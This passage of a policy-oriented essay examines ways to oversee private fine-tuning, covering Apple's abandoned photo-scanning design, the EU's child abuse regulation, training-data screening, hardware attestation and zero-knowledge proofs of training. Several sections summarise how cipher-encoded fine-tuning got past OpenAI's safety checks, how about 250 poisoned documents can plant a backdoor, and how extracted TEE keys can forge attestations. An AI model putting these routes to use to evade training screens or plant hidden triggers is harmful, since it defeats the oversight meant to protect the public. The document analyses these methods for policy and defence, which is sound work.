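Such opportunities can disappear. ADP, for example, encrypts cloud backups, which are the kind of readable copy Blaze had in mind. The British government can therefore reasonably argue that past success doesn't guarantee future access, although it has not published evidence of how many investigations ADP has obstructed. Hacking also takes time and money, so it suits large investigations better than ordinary ones.

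The remaining harm is probably greatest where police don't yet have a suspect. A company that can't read messages can't search them for images of child abuse, and targeted hacking can't replace such searches as a way to find unknown offenders. That problem led to Apple's abandoned 2021 plan to check photographs on customers' phones and to the EU's disputed proposal for a child abuse regulation.

### Findings from thirty years of disputes

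1. **An access requirement affects people whom no one suspects.** The British order was meant to support individual warrants, but it led Apple to withdraw ADP from its customers across the country.
2. **Systems built for lawful access attract spies, and capable companies can fail to protect them.** The 2024 intrusion into American telephone companies is the clearest case.
3. **Officials have overstated how much evidence encryption would cost them.** The 1992 wiretap forecast failed, although the losses since end-to-end encryption became common are real and poorly measured.
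4. **Investigators can often reach a known suspect without weakening everyone's product.** The FBI opened the San Bernardino phone without Apple's help, and European police read EncroChat messages. The same methods do much less to reveal suspects whom nobody has identified.
5. **Rules on encryption bind companies more effectively than individuals.** US export controls weakened commercial products for years but did not stop PGP from spreading abroad.

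## Scanning on the user's device, for messages and for training data

Client-side scanning means checking content on the user's device, before encryption or after decryption. Supporters see it as a way to find unknown offenders without giving anyone a key to everybody's messages. The same idea could apply to fine-tuning. A program on a hospital's server could check each training example before the model learns from it, without the records leaving the hospital.

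Internet companies have scanned uploads on their own servers for years. They compare pictures with lists of known child abuse images, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) maintains in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain. End-to-end encryption prevents this scanning. *Bugs in our pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) describes client-side scanning as nearly the same procedure moved to the phone, where the pictures are still readable.

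### Apple's 2021 design

Apple published the first concrete design for scanning on the user's device in August 2021. It covered only photos that a phone was about to upload to iCloud, so people could avoid it by turning off iCloud Photos.

Shrinking or re-saving a picture changes its file, so a scanner that looks only for identical files would miss these copies. Apple's program, NeuralHash, used a neural network to reduce each photo to a 96-bit fingerprint that was meant to stay the same after such changes and almost never match the fingerprint of an unrelated picture.

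The fingerprints to search for would come from NCMEC and other child-safety organisations. Apple planned to use only fingerprints supplied by at least two organisations under different governments. It would disguise every entry with a secret number before putting the list on phones, so that nobody could read the fingerprints off a device.

The matching had to work without telling the phone which photos matched, and without telling Apple anything about the rest. In simplified form, let $H(x)$ turn a fingerprint $x$ into an element of a mathematical group in which it is easy to raise an element to a power but infeasible to work out afterwards which power it was. Apple picks a secret number $a$. It gives every phone the disguised entries $H(x)^a$, a fixed element $G$, and $L = G^a$. For a photo with fingerprint $y$, the phone takes the entry $P$ from the place in the list where $y$ would belong,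 picks random numbers $b$ and $c$, and computes

$$Q = H(y)^b \, G^c, \qquad S = P^b \, L^c$$

The phone encrypts a small packet about the photo using $S$ as the key, and uploads the packet with $Q$. Apple raises $Q$ to its secret power $a$ and gets $Q^a = H(y)^{ab} G^{ac}$. If the photo is on the list, then $P = H(y)^a$, so $S = Q^a$ and Apple can decrypt the packet. Otherwise $S$ and $Q^a$ differ, and Apple cannot decrypt it.

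An open packet contained a low-resolution copy of the photo, locked inside a second layer, and one share of the key to that layer. Apple needed about 30 shares to rebuild the key. The shares worked like points on a curve. With a threshold of two, the curve would be a straight line such as $h = 7 + 3t$, and the key would be 7, its height at $t = 0$. Infinitely many lines pass through one share, such as (1, 10), but only one of them also passes through (2, 13). Phones would also occasionally upload fake matches so that Apple couldn't count an account's real matches while they were below the threshold.

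Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's server would check the low-resolution copies with a different fingerprinting method, and then a person would look at them. If the reviewer confirmed that they were abuse images, Apple would close the account and report it to NCMEC.

Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year, mainly because it would flag an account only after thirty matches. Apple assumed one false match per million photos, so someone with 100,000 photos would have roughly a one in ten chance of a single false match and practically no chance of thirty. This holds only if false matches are independent, and false matches among thirty near-identical photos of the same scene would not be.

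### Why Apple dropped the plan

Security researchers and civil liberties groups objected at once. Within two weeks a programmer had extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's existing software, and others had made pairs of different images with the same fingerprint. Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one and that the second check on its server would catch such false matches.

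Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and cancelled it in December 2022, when it also announced Advanced Data Protection. It gave its fullest explanation in a 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group that wanted Apple to revive the plan. Apple wrote that scanning people's private iCloud data would create new openings for data thieves, and that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance. Critics had made both arguments in 2021, when Apple rejected them.

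Apple kept a narrower feature that warns children on their own device when a message contains nudity. It doesn't report anything to Apple or the police, so it avoids much of what people objected to.

### The objections and the replies

*Bugs in our pockets* has fourteen authors, many of whom had also written *Keys under doormats*. They found no design that would substantially help the police without seriously endangering law-abiding people. Levy and Robinson, the GCHQ officials behind the ghost proposal, disagreed in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022). They saw no reason why engineers couldn't build client-side scanning safely for many situations, though they accepted that it needed more work.

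One dispute is about whether users can trust the list of fingerprints, which they can't inspect because possessing the images is a crime in many countries and publishing the fingerprints would help offenders evade detection. Everyone with a phone would therefore have to trust the organisations that compile the list, and Abelson and colleagues expect foreign states to try to infiltrate or hack them. Levy and Robinson would have child-protection organisations control the list instead of governments. Apple had promised to publish a checksum of the whole list so users could confirm that everyone had the same one. These measures would make it hard to target one person or slip in an entry for one government, but users still couldn't see what the scan was looking for.

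Abelson and colleagues also expect governments to add new targets. "Once capabilities are built, reasons will be found to make use of them," they write. Their examples include terrorist recruitment, which the EU had already raised, and intimate pictures posted without consent. They think copyright owners might sue to have infringing files blocked, and that authoritarian governments would search for political opponents. Apple said it would refuse any such demand. Defenders can add that a government determined to add a target could order a new scanner anyway. That is true, but a company that already runs a scanner can't use Apple's strongest argument in the San Bernardino case, which was that the FBI's tool didn't exist yet. British law also lets the government give a company its order in secret.

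Scanners can miss offenders and flag innocent people. An offender who knows how the scanner works can alter a picture until its fingerprint changes. Abelson and colleagues mention a list of about 5,000 words for drugs and guns that Europol uses to search text. Searching everyone's phone for those words would flag journalists, novelists and hunters. Human reviewers can catch such mistakes, but Facebook alone reported more than 20 million suspected cases of abuse material in a single year, and more alarms would make the serious ones easier to miss.

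Levy and Robinson answer that a service can require several checks before it refers anyone to the police. Their answer is fairly convincing for known images, since different images rarely share a fingerprint by accident and a threshold removes most of the remaining mistakes. The IWF wrote in November 2025 that matching known images is effective and protects privacy, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). The answer is much weaker for new images and for grooming, where an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes. A machine-learning classifier has to judge these without a known original to compare them with.

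The last objection is that scanners could make phones less secure. A scanner on every phone gives attackers more places to break in than one on a company's guarded servers, and it lets them study the software at leisure, as people did with NeuralHash. An abusive partner with access to the phone might also misuse the scanner. Abelson and colleagues note that French and Dutch police got into EncroChat by taking over its trusted update server and sending out a doctored app. Someone who took over a scanner's updates could do the same to far more people. Levy and Robinson thought careful design could keep this risk acceptable. Apple's encryption limited what a thief could learn from the list stored on the phone, but it couldn't prevent a malicious update.

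### The EU's child sexual abuse regulation

The EU has argued for more than four years about whether to require scanning. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a regulation in May 2022 that opponents call Chat Control. According to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026), the draft included client-side scanning of end-to-end encrypted messages. The European Parliament rejected this in 2023.

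In November 2025, national governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, settled on a position that left out mandatory scanning. According to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*, this put them at odds with both the Commission and Parliament. Parliament wants authorities to be able to order scanning only of particular users, while the governments would let companies scan everyone but not require them to scan.

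Voluntary scanning of private messages needs special permission under EU privacy law, and a temporary law first provided it in 2021. Parliament voted down an extension in March 2026, so the law lapsed on 3 April. Meister (2026) reported in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* that some large companies kept scanning anyway. The EU restored the law in July. It now expires on 3 April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*. Alexandersson (2026) writes in *Chat Control 2* that, from February 2027, companies relying on the law must publish their numbers of matches and false positives, along with their error rates. Those figures should show how well scanning works outside a laboratory.

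The permanent regulation is still under negotiation. Meister reported in June that the three institutions had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content, which would probably rule out client-side scanning. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note from the same month, instead describes an agreement that keeps encrypted communications within the regulation's scope but gives providers no duty to decrypt them or create access to them. Under the Council's version, a company would have no duty to scan encrypted messages but might still be free to do so voluntarily.

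This possibility became a current political issue in early December. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, describes a leaked proposal from Ireland, which currently chairs the Council. The German Bar Association warns that under the proposal, the rules on voluntary scanning would no longer explicitly protect encrypted messages, which could permit scanning on users' devices. The campaigner and former MEP Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. Germany's data protection authorities had already called client-side scanning disproportionate in a May resolution announced by their joint conference, DSK (2026).

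The governments' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a negotiating mandate. Reuter, writing that afternoon, reported no outcome. Negotiators are due to meet on 8 December, when Ireland hopes to finish the talks. At least nine governments want to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament insists on limiting searches to known images and requiring advance approval for searches of particular users. If the talks fail, the temporary law stays in force.

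### Screening training data

For fine-tuning, the equivalent of client-side scanning is a classifier on the participant's device that checks each training example before the model learns from it. The classifier could delete a prohibited example, warn the device's owner, or report it to an outside party. *FedDetox* takes the first approach and cleans toxic text from participants' data before training.

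Fingerprints would be of little use for screening training data. An abuse image on NCMEC's list is itself illegal, but someone who wants to teach a model to build nerve agents doesn't need any particular document, and could have another AI model reword every sentence. The screen would have to recognise a topic or a purpose, which is closer to the hard problem of detecting grooming than to the easier one of matching known pictures.

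A hospital would find such a classifier hard to inspect, since its rules are spread over millions of weights. The hospital would still be better off than a phone owner in some ways, because a regulator can publish a description of the prohibited topics and outside experts can legally test the classifier on most of them. Biology is harder to handle, because a classifier trained on dangerous protocols might leak some of them to attackers, who can sometimes extract training data from a model they hold. Abelson and colleagues raise the same concern about machine-learning scanners for abuse images.

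The screen would also be easy to extend. An update could turn a screen for nerve agents into one for copyrighted novels, and publishers would have reason to want this. A hobbyist training a model on a favourite novelist would notice that change, but if the screen deleted examples without telling users, people might not notice that their government had quietly added political texts. A consortium could protect itself by requiring every member to approve each update, but phone users can't realistically do that.

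Scanning could also create new weaknesses. A scanning program would read every record in a hospital's training set, so if it could send reports out, a hacker who controlled it could use it to steal patient data. A screen that only deletes examples needs no outside connection, but it could still do harm if, for example, an attacker changed it to remove every record of a particular drug's side effects.

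### A million false alarms

Errors would be a bigger problem for reporting than for deletion. Suppose a federation has a billion training examples, of which 100 are prohibited. The classifier catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones, which would be good performance for a difficult topic. It raises 90 real alarms and about a million false ones, so roughly one alarm in 11,000 is real.

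In general, if a share $p$ of the examples is prohibited, the detection rate is $d$ and the false alarm rate is $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

Here $p$ is one in ten million, and this matters far more than the quality of the classifier. Even perfect detection would add only ten more real alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the classifier could make only about one mistake per 11 million harmless examples. The same classifier would do well if prohibited examples were common:

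| Prohibited examples in a billion | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | about 1,000,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 999,900 | 1 in 12 |
| 10,000,000 | 9,000,000 | 990,000 | 9 in 10 |

At a minute each, reviewing a million alarms would take one person eight or nine years of full-time work. The reviewer would also have to read a million private records that had nothing wrong with them, which defeats the purpose of keeping the data on the device.

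Deletion avoids most of this. Throwing out a million harmless examples removes only a thousandth of the federation's data, and nobody has to read them. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out a far larger share without weakening their models outside the removed topics. But the losses would be uneven, and a poisons unit might lose many of its most useful records.

Counting alarms per participant also helps a lot. Suppose the billion examples belong to 10,000 participants with 100,000 each, and one of them holds all 100 prohibited examples. If errors were spread evenly, an ordinary participant would have about 100 false alarms and almost never more than 150, while the one with the prohibited examples would have about 190 alarms. A version of Apple's threshold could keep each participant's count secret until it passed 150, and the federation would have one participant to investigate instead of a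 million examples.

This works less well in practice, because false alarms cluster. The poisons unit might have ten thousand false alarms and would always look like the worst offender. Someone could also spread the prohibited examples over 100 accounts, so that each had about 101 alarms instead of 100.

A hundred bad examples in a billion would probably teach a model very little about a subject, but they could be more dangerous if someone used them to plant a backdoor. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 documents in the pretraining data could plant a simple backdoor, which made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The number of documents needed hardly changed as the models and their training data grew.

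### When the owner controls the software

Apple controls the iPhone's operating system, so it could have made its scanner hard to remove. People who fine-tune open-weight models mostly use open-source software on their own computers. They can delete the screening step, or run the classifier on one set of examples and train on another.

Many offenders use whatever messaging app is on their phone, and a built-in scanner would catch some of them because they never thought about it. But someone who fine-tunes a model for an attack has already chosen a model, installed the training software and collected the data, so removing a filter is a small extra step.

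Screening is therefore most useful where participants want it to work or don't control the software. In a phone federation, the company writes the app, and few customers would try to alter it. Most hospitals in a consortium would welcome a program that catches a corrupted dataset before it damages their model. A dishonest hospital could still skip the check, and under secure aggregation the coordinator would see only the sum of the updates. Hardware attestation might give the coordinator evidence that the screening code ran. On a home computer, users can turn screening off if they know how.

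### Harmless examples that add up

Even a screen that no one has tampered with can miss harm that isn't visible in any single example. Halawi, Wei and colleagues demonstrated this in *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), using OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4. They first trained the model to read and write in a cipher. Then they trained it on harmful requests and answers in that cipher, which looked like scrambled text to anyone checking the data. The model complied with encoded harmful requests 99 percent of the time but still refused the same requests in plain English. A screen could reject all scrambled text, but the same trick might work with a code that looks like ordinary sentences.

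Scanning can fail even when nobody is hiding anything. Betley and colleagues' model became misaligned when fine-tuned on code with security flaws, but not when the training data showed users requesting the same code for a security class. A classifier that flagged security flaws could not have told the two datasets apart. Ordinary chemistry textbook passages may also be harmless individually but useful to a poisoner as a set.

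A classifier could look at groups of examples instead, but there are too many groups to check. A billion examples form about $5 \times 10^{17}$ pairs, and a dangerous combination might need ten examples or a hundred. A screen could summarise a whole dataset and judge the summary, which would catch crude cases, such as a dataset containing only chemistry procedures.

In a federation, one laboratory's machine may hold data covering half the steps of a dangerous procedure while another's holds the rest, so both datasets could pass a scan. The steps come together only in the combined model, so the coordinator would have a better chance of finding them by testing that model's weights.

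## Hardware attestation of the code that ran

A hospital in a consortium can skip the agreed screening without the coordinator noticing, but some processors can provide evidence of which code ran. These processors contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs in it. They can also produce an attestation, a signed report of which code is running in that area.

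Chip makers developed server TEEs mainly for cloud computing. A bank that rents a server normally has to trust the cloud company's staff, since anyone who administers the machine can read its memory. A processor with a TEE encrypts the bank's memory with a key that the administrators' software can't reach, and detects tampering with that memory. AMD and Intel sell server processors that protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip extends this protection to graphics processors, which do most AI training.

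### One attestation from start to finish

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* how hardware attestation works on AMD's processors. Suppose a hospital will send patient records to a rented server only if the server runs a particular training program.

1. The program's developers publish its source code in a form that anyone can compile into exactly the same file. The hospital uses that file to calculate the measurement it should see.
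2. When the server loads the program, a separate security processor on the AMD chip measures it, by computing a hash of everything in its starting memory. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. Unlike the picture fingerprints in Apple's scanner, it changes completely if a single byte changes.
3. The hospital sends a random number. The program creates a fresh pair of encryption keys, keeps the private one inside the TEE, and passes the security processor a hash of the public key and the hospital's number.
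4. The security processor signs a report containing the measurement, this hash and the chip's firmware version. Its signing key comes from secrets that AMD burned into the chip at the factory.
5. The hospital uses AMD's certificates to confirm that a genuine AMD chip signed the report. It then compares the measurement with the expected one, and checks its random number, which rules out an old report, and the firmware version.
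6. If everything matches, the hospital encrypts its records with the public key and sends them. Only the program inside the TEE has the private key to decrypt them.

The security processor builds the measurement one page of memory at a time. If $H$ is the hash function, the running value after page $i$ is

$$d_i = H\big(d_{i-1},\ H(\text{page}_i),\ \text{address}_i,\ \ldots\big)$$

Each value includes the one before it, so the last value depends on every page, its position and the order in which the pages were loaded. It does not depend on anything the program reads later, such as training data. An attestation of this kind therefore shows which training program started, but not what it trained on.

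### Google's servers and its users' data

The best-developed use of attestation lets people check a company's servers. In ordinary federated learning, phone owners have to trust the company not to look at individual updates. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's attempt to replace that trust with evidence.

A program called the ledger runs in a TEE and holds the keys to everything the phones upload. Before uploading, a phone checks the ledger's attestation and a policy that lists every program that may ever process its data. It then encrypts the data so that only the ledger can unlock it. Other programs, also in TEEs, must attest to the ledger, which releases a key only if the policy allows it and records each use. In one example policy, one program selects the relevant data and another adds it up with differential privacy at $\varepsilon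 \le 1$, and each may use the data only once. Without the single-use limit, an analyst could repeat the sum 100 times with fresh noise and average the results, cutting the noise to a tenth.

Google already uses a version of this in its Recorder app. According to *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025), the app encrypts transcripts from users who have agreed to share them and sends them to a TEE, where a 4-billion-parameter language model sorts them by topic. Google receives only totals with noise added, and outsiders can check that the attested programs match the published code. Lagzdin and Ramage say the guarantee is subject to "known weaknesses in current-generation TEEs".

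Google reduced its dependence on the hardware in 2026. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes Google's system, in which phones encrypt their contributions so that the server can add them up without decrypting any of them. Small committees of phones help to unlock the total, which already has noise added. The TEE provides evidence that the server is following the protocol, and if it fails, individual contributions stay encrypted. Google is using the system to measure how well Android's on-device safety warnings work, but has not announced using it to train models.

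These systems protect phone owners from Google, and they would help an auditor find out what Google's servers did with the data, but they provide no evidence about the phones. On the phones, Eichner and colleagues rely on published code, because TEEs are not widely available on users' devices and the code has to fit into other companies' apps. Someone with a modified app could still send a harmful update.

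### Attesting to an authority

Oversight of private fine-tuning would mostly need attestation in the opposite direction. A hospital's or hobbyist's own machine would produce signed evidence of what it had trained, and a regulator would check it. This would use the same technology but raise very different political questions.

The main objection is that a person's device would report on them to someone else, using a signing key they can never control. An authority would also have to decide which programs are acceptable. If the law allowed fine-tuning only with approved programs, a hobbyist who fixed a bug in the training software would change its measurement and need permission to use it. A government could later remove software it disliked from the approved list for unrelated reasons, just as it could expand the purpose of client-side scanning.

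Defenders of attestation reply that it reveals far less than scanning. An attestation report contains hashes, so the regulator learns that an approved program processed a certain dataset but sees none of the data. Attestation is also voluntary, so a hospital can attest the model it wants approved for use on patients and run anything else without attestation.

This reply is convincing as long as people attest to gain something, such as a licence. It is much weaker if the law requires everyone who trains a model to attest, because refusing would mean giving up training. Private companies can produce a similar result without a law. For example, some banking apps already do not run on phones whose owners have replaced the operating system.

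### A signed record for every training step

An attestation made when training starts can't show that a hospital screened its data in a later round. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by having the hardware sign a record of each step. Every record contains hashes of the step's inputs, code and output, and an auditor checks that the hashes match from one step to the next.

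Suppose a hospital has a dataset with hash 71, and the screening program turns it into a cleaned dataset with hash 38. If the hospital trains on the cleaned dataset, the training record lists 38 as its input. If it skips the screening and trains on the original data, the record lists 71, which doesn't match the output of any screening step. The auditor can detect the violation without seeing any patient records. The auditor can use the same method to detect a coordinator leaving out one hospital's update, or a hospital skipping the privacy noise. Real hashes are far longer, and the hospital mixes a random value into the dataset's hash so that nobody can use it to test guesses about the contents.

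Ordinary TEEs try to keep data both secret and unaltered, and a secret that leaks from one can help an attacker fake its attestations. Guo and colleagues' alternative, which they call an exclave, prevents anyone from altering the code or data but does not try to hide them. The only secret is the signing key, which stays in the separate security processor. This answers part of the objection about devices and their owners, since a hospital could watch everything its own exclave did.

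Guo and colleagues tested the system with four participants and six small models, the largest with 124 million parameters. Training was 5 to 11 percent slower than on unprotected machines, depending on the model. Screening each participant's text for toxic language took 257 seconds and added about 2 percent to the training time of the largest model. Auditing simulated records from 100 participants over 1,000 rounds took 19 seconds. AMD's current processors can't run a true exclave without a firmware change that only AMD can make, so the researchers used an approximation with slightly weaker security.

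*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for larger language models, built on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. The system produces signed statements that a model was fine-tuned from a particular base model on a particular dataset, that it achieved a certain score on a test, or that it gave a certain answer.

Large datasets caused a problem, because they don't fit in protected memory. The program has to read examples from an ordinary disk during training, usually in random order, and someone could change the disk in the meantime. Hashing each example as the program reads it catches such changes, but an ordinary hash of the whole sequence would come out differently for every order. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead multiply the hashes together and keep the remainder after dividing by a large prime $q$:

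$$\mathrm{MSH} = \prod_i h(x_i) \bmod q$$

If three examples hash to 3, 5 and 7, their product is 105 in any order, and dividing it by $q = 11$ leaves a remainder of 6. Replacing the example that hashes to 5 with one that hashes to 4 changes the product to 84 and the remainder to 7. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime for $q$, which makes it infeasible to find a substitute dataset with the same remainder.

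The extra time depends on how much other work the computer does for each example:

| Task | Data in protected memory | Data read from disk |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing a dataset | 0.4% | 37.6% |
| Fine-tuning an adapter (three models, 3.8 to 8 billion parameters) | 0.1–0.2% | 1.4–2.3% |
| Testing a model on multiple-choice questions | 0.9–2.5% | 7.7–11.2% |

Training an adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took about four and a half hours, and Chantasantitam and colleagues' method added between half a minute and four minutes. Their comparison excludes the overhead of the TEE itself, since the baseline machine already had it switched on. Guo and colleagues measured that overhead at 1 to 7 percent in their own tests.

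Both costs are low enough to be a poor reason to reject attestation for models of this size, but the models most worth auditing are much larger. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that the model fits in one graphics processor's memory, and the 94 GB on their machine is far too little for GLM-5.3. They leave training across several machines to future work. *AFTUNE*, the system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), avoids the problem by training outside the TEE. The provider trains at full speed on ordinary chips, records hashes of the model's state along the way, and later recomputes blocks of the training inside a processor's TEE to check them.

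### How a hospital consortium could use it

Suppose five hospitals jointly fine-tune a model to draft discharge letters. Their regulator wants evidence that only approved code accessed the model and that the fine-tuned model passed a specified safety test, which requires it to refuse at least 950 of 1,000 harmful requests.

1. The consortium and the regulator publish the measurements of the approved programs for screening, training, combining updates and testing, along with the hash of the base model.
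2. Each hospital commits to its dataset by submitting the hash. The screening program runs on the hospital's own machine and produces a signed record.
3. In each round, the approved training program checks that it has the current model and the screened data. It trains, clips the update to the agreed limit and masks it for secure aggregation. The coordinator's machine signs a record of combining the updates.
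4. After the last round, the testing program loads the final model in a TEE, asks the 1,000 questions and signs the score together with the model's hash.
5. The server that the doctors use attests the hash of the model it is running, and the regulator compares it with the one from the test.

The regulator ends up with hashes, signatures and a score, say 962, but no patient records, individual updates or weights. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests inside TEEs so that neither the model nor the test data leaves them. The regulator could therefore keep its questions secret, which would stop the consortium from training the model to pass that particular test.

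No published experiment covers this whole chain. Guo and colleagues tested a federation with small models, and Chantasantitam and colleagues tested larger models on one machine. Eichner and colleagues suggest that the institutions instead upload encrypted data to TEEs in one place and train there. This would be easier to build and check, but some hospitals may not be allowed to send records off their premises, even encrypted.

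### Approved code can produce a harmful model

Asad and colleagues write that a measurement "is identity, not behavior". If the approved training program contains a backdoor, a valid attestation confirms that the backdoored program ran. Publishing the source code lets outsiders look for such flaws, though they may miss some.

Data is a bigger problem, because Guo and colleagues do not try to detect datasets poisoned before training. Their records can show that a screen ran on a dataset, but not that the screen caught everything or that the data describes real patients. The encoded requests that researchers once used to get past OpenAI's fine-tuning checks could also get past an attested screen. A model with a hidden trigger could still get a genuine score of 962 on the safety test.

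Attestation also can't show that no other training took place. Guo and colleagues describe each record as proof that at least one run of the code produced the stated output. A hospital could complete an attested training run, copy the model, and fine-tune the copy on a computer without a TEE. The copy would have a different hash, so the regulator would notice if the doctors' server used it, but someone who kept the copy for private use would never have to show its hash.

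A developer could prevent this by keeping a model's weights encrypted and releasing the key only to TEEs running approved fine-tuning software, much as Google's ledger does with users' data. Attestation would then control fine-tuning as well as document it. But the model would no longer be open-weight, and models already in circulation would be unaffected.

### When the person being checked owns the machine

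According to Asad and colleagues and SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, researchers in 2025 and 2026 recovered the signing keys of leading TEEs, in one case using only software. Anyone with such a key can sign a report claiming that any program ran, and the signature will look genuine. Manufacturers can fix known software flaws, and verifiers can then reject old firmware and revoked keys. Physical attacks are harder to deal with. Intel and AMD exclude them from what their products protect against, as do the designs by Eichner, Guo, Chantasantitam and their colleagues.

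This assumption is reasonable in a large data centre. A cloud company has little to gain from attacking its own machines to help one customer cheat, and it would lose a lot of business if anyone found out. The assumption fails for a home computer, where the person with a reason to cheat owns the machine and can spend months attacking it. Most home computers also lack the necessary hardware, since these experiments used a data-centre graphics processor.

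So attestation is least reliable where auditing is already hardest. A regulator could give a good deal of weight to a report from a major cloud provider. A report from a hospital's own server room would still be useful, because the hospital could lose its licence and an inspector can visit. The same report from a stranger on an open network would be worth much less, and other members of the network would have no good way to judge it.

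### Proving where a machine is

An ordinary attestation doesn't show where a machine is, so a verifier can't tell a guarded data centre from somebody's garage. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds a second signature, from the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip in many servers that records what software the machine started with. If the cloud company certifies the chips in its own data centres, a verifier can compare the chip's record with the TEE's attestation and confirm that both came from the same physical machine. The researchers built a prototype on Google Cloud with Intel processors. AMD's current processors lack a feature it needs.

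Proof of Cloud would make it much harder to pass off an attestation forged at home as genuine, but it would require trust in the cloud company as well as the chip maker. If a regulator accepted only attestations from recognised data centres, the hospitals would have to train on rented machines instead of their own. They could still keep their data private, but they would give up much of the independence that draws people to decentralised fine-tuning.

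A separate set of proposals would locate individual AI chips, mainly to catch smuggling to China. The leading method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply takes time $t$, the chip's distance $d$ from the server is limited by

$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where $c$ is about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply within 4 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Delays on the network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. The server also needs a signature to know which chip answered, so a stolen key would undermine this check too.

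IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that developers could add location checks in software soon and fairly cheaply. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes how researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared five kinds of check. Only physical inspections and timed signals met the researchers' requirements of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. The researchers still consider the limitations of timed signals serious.

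The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) wrote in November that negotiators were working it into the annual defence bill and that a final text was expected in December. Timed signals are one of several verification methods the government could choose. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told Congressman Bill Foster that the company could do the tracking. Foster said they had put nothing in writing.

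CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the objection about devices and their owners here too, asking whether built-in controls would preserve the world's trust in American technology. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, replies that timed signals protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. That is largely right for a check that reveals only a rough distance. But such a check can't help much with auditing fine-tuning, because it shows only which region a chip is in, not what its owner is training.

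## Mathematical proofs that training followed the rules

An owner who extracts the signing key from a processor can forge its attestations. A mathematical proof of training avoids this weakness because it doesn't rely on a secret inside the hardware. The trainer publishes a file that anyone can check on a laptop without trusting the trainer, the chip maker or the machine that did the work. Producing the file takes far longer than the training, so researchers have also developed faster methods that require more trust or expose more data.

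### A commitment and a proof in small numbers

A commitment is a value computed from some data. The trainer can publish it without revealing anything about the data, but can't later swap in different data that matches the same value. One kind of commitment is a hash with a random value mixed in, like the one that protects a hospital's dataset during attestation. Proofs of training often use another kind, which lets people do arithmetic on the hidden numbers.

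In a toy version, the trainer commits to a number $m$ by picking a random number $r$ and publishing

$$C(m, r) = 2^m \cdot 3^r \bmod 23$$

where "mod 23" means the remainder after dividing by 23. Suppose that one weight in a model is 3 and a training step adds 2 to it.

| | Secret value | Random number | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weight | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Update | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| New weight | 5 | 7 | 18 |

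The verifier sees only the last column. Multiplying two commitments adds the numbers inside them, so the verifier works out 4 × 16 = 64, divides by 23 and gets a remainder of 18. This matches the third commitment, so the new weight is the old weight plus the update. The verifier doesn't learn any of the three values, because each commitment fits every possible value. The 4, for example, could also contain a weight of 0, with 3 as the random number. This is a small zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about the data behind it.

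With numbers this small, the trainer could cheat by later claiming that the 4 had contained 0 all along. Real systems use numbers more than 70 digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second set of contents for one that long.

A training step also involves billions of multiplications, too many to check one by one, so the trainer expresses the calculation as a claim that two polynomials are equal, and the verifier tests the claim at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ in one variable agree at no more than $d$ points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) choose the point from about $2^{254}$ possibilities, so a false claim has practically no chance of passing. For functions that aren't simple arithmetic, the trainer proves that every pair of input and output appears in a published table.

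### One fine-tuning run from start to finish

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, describe a complete procedure for training an adapter:

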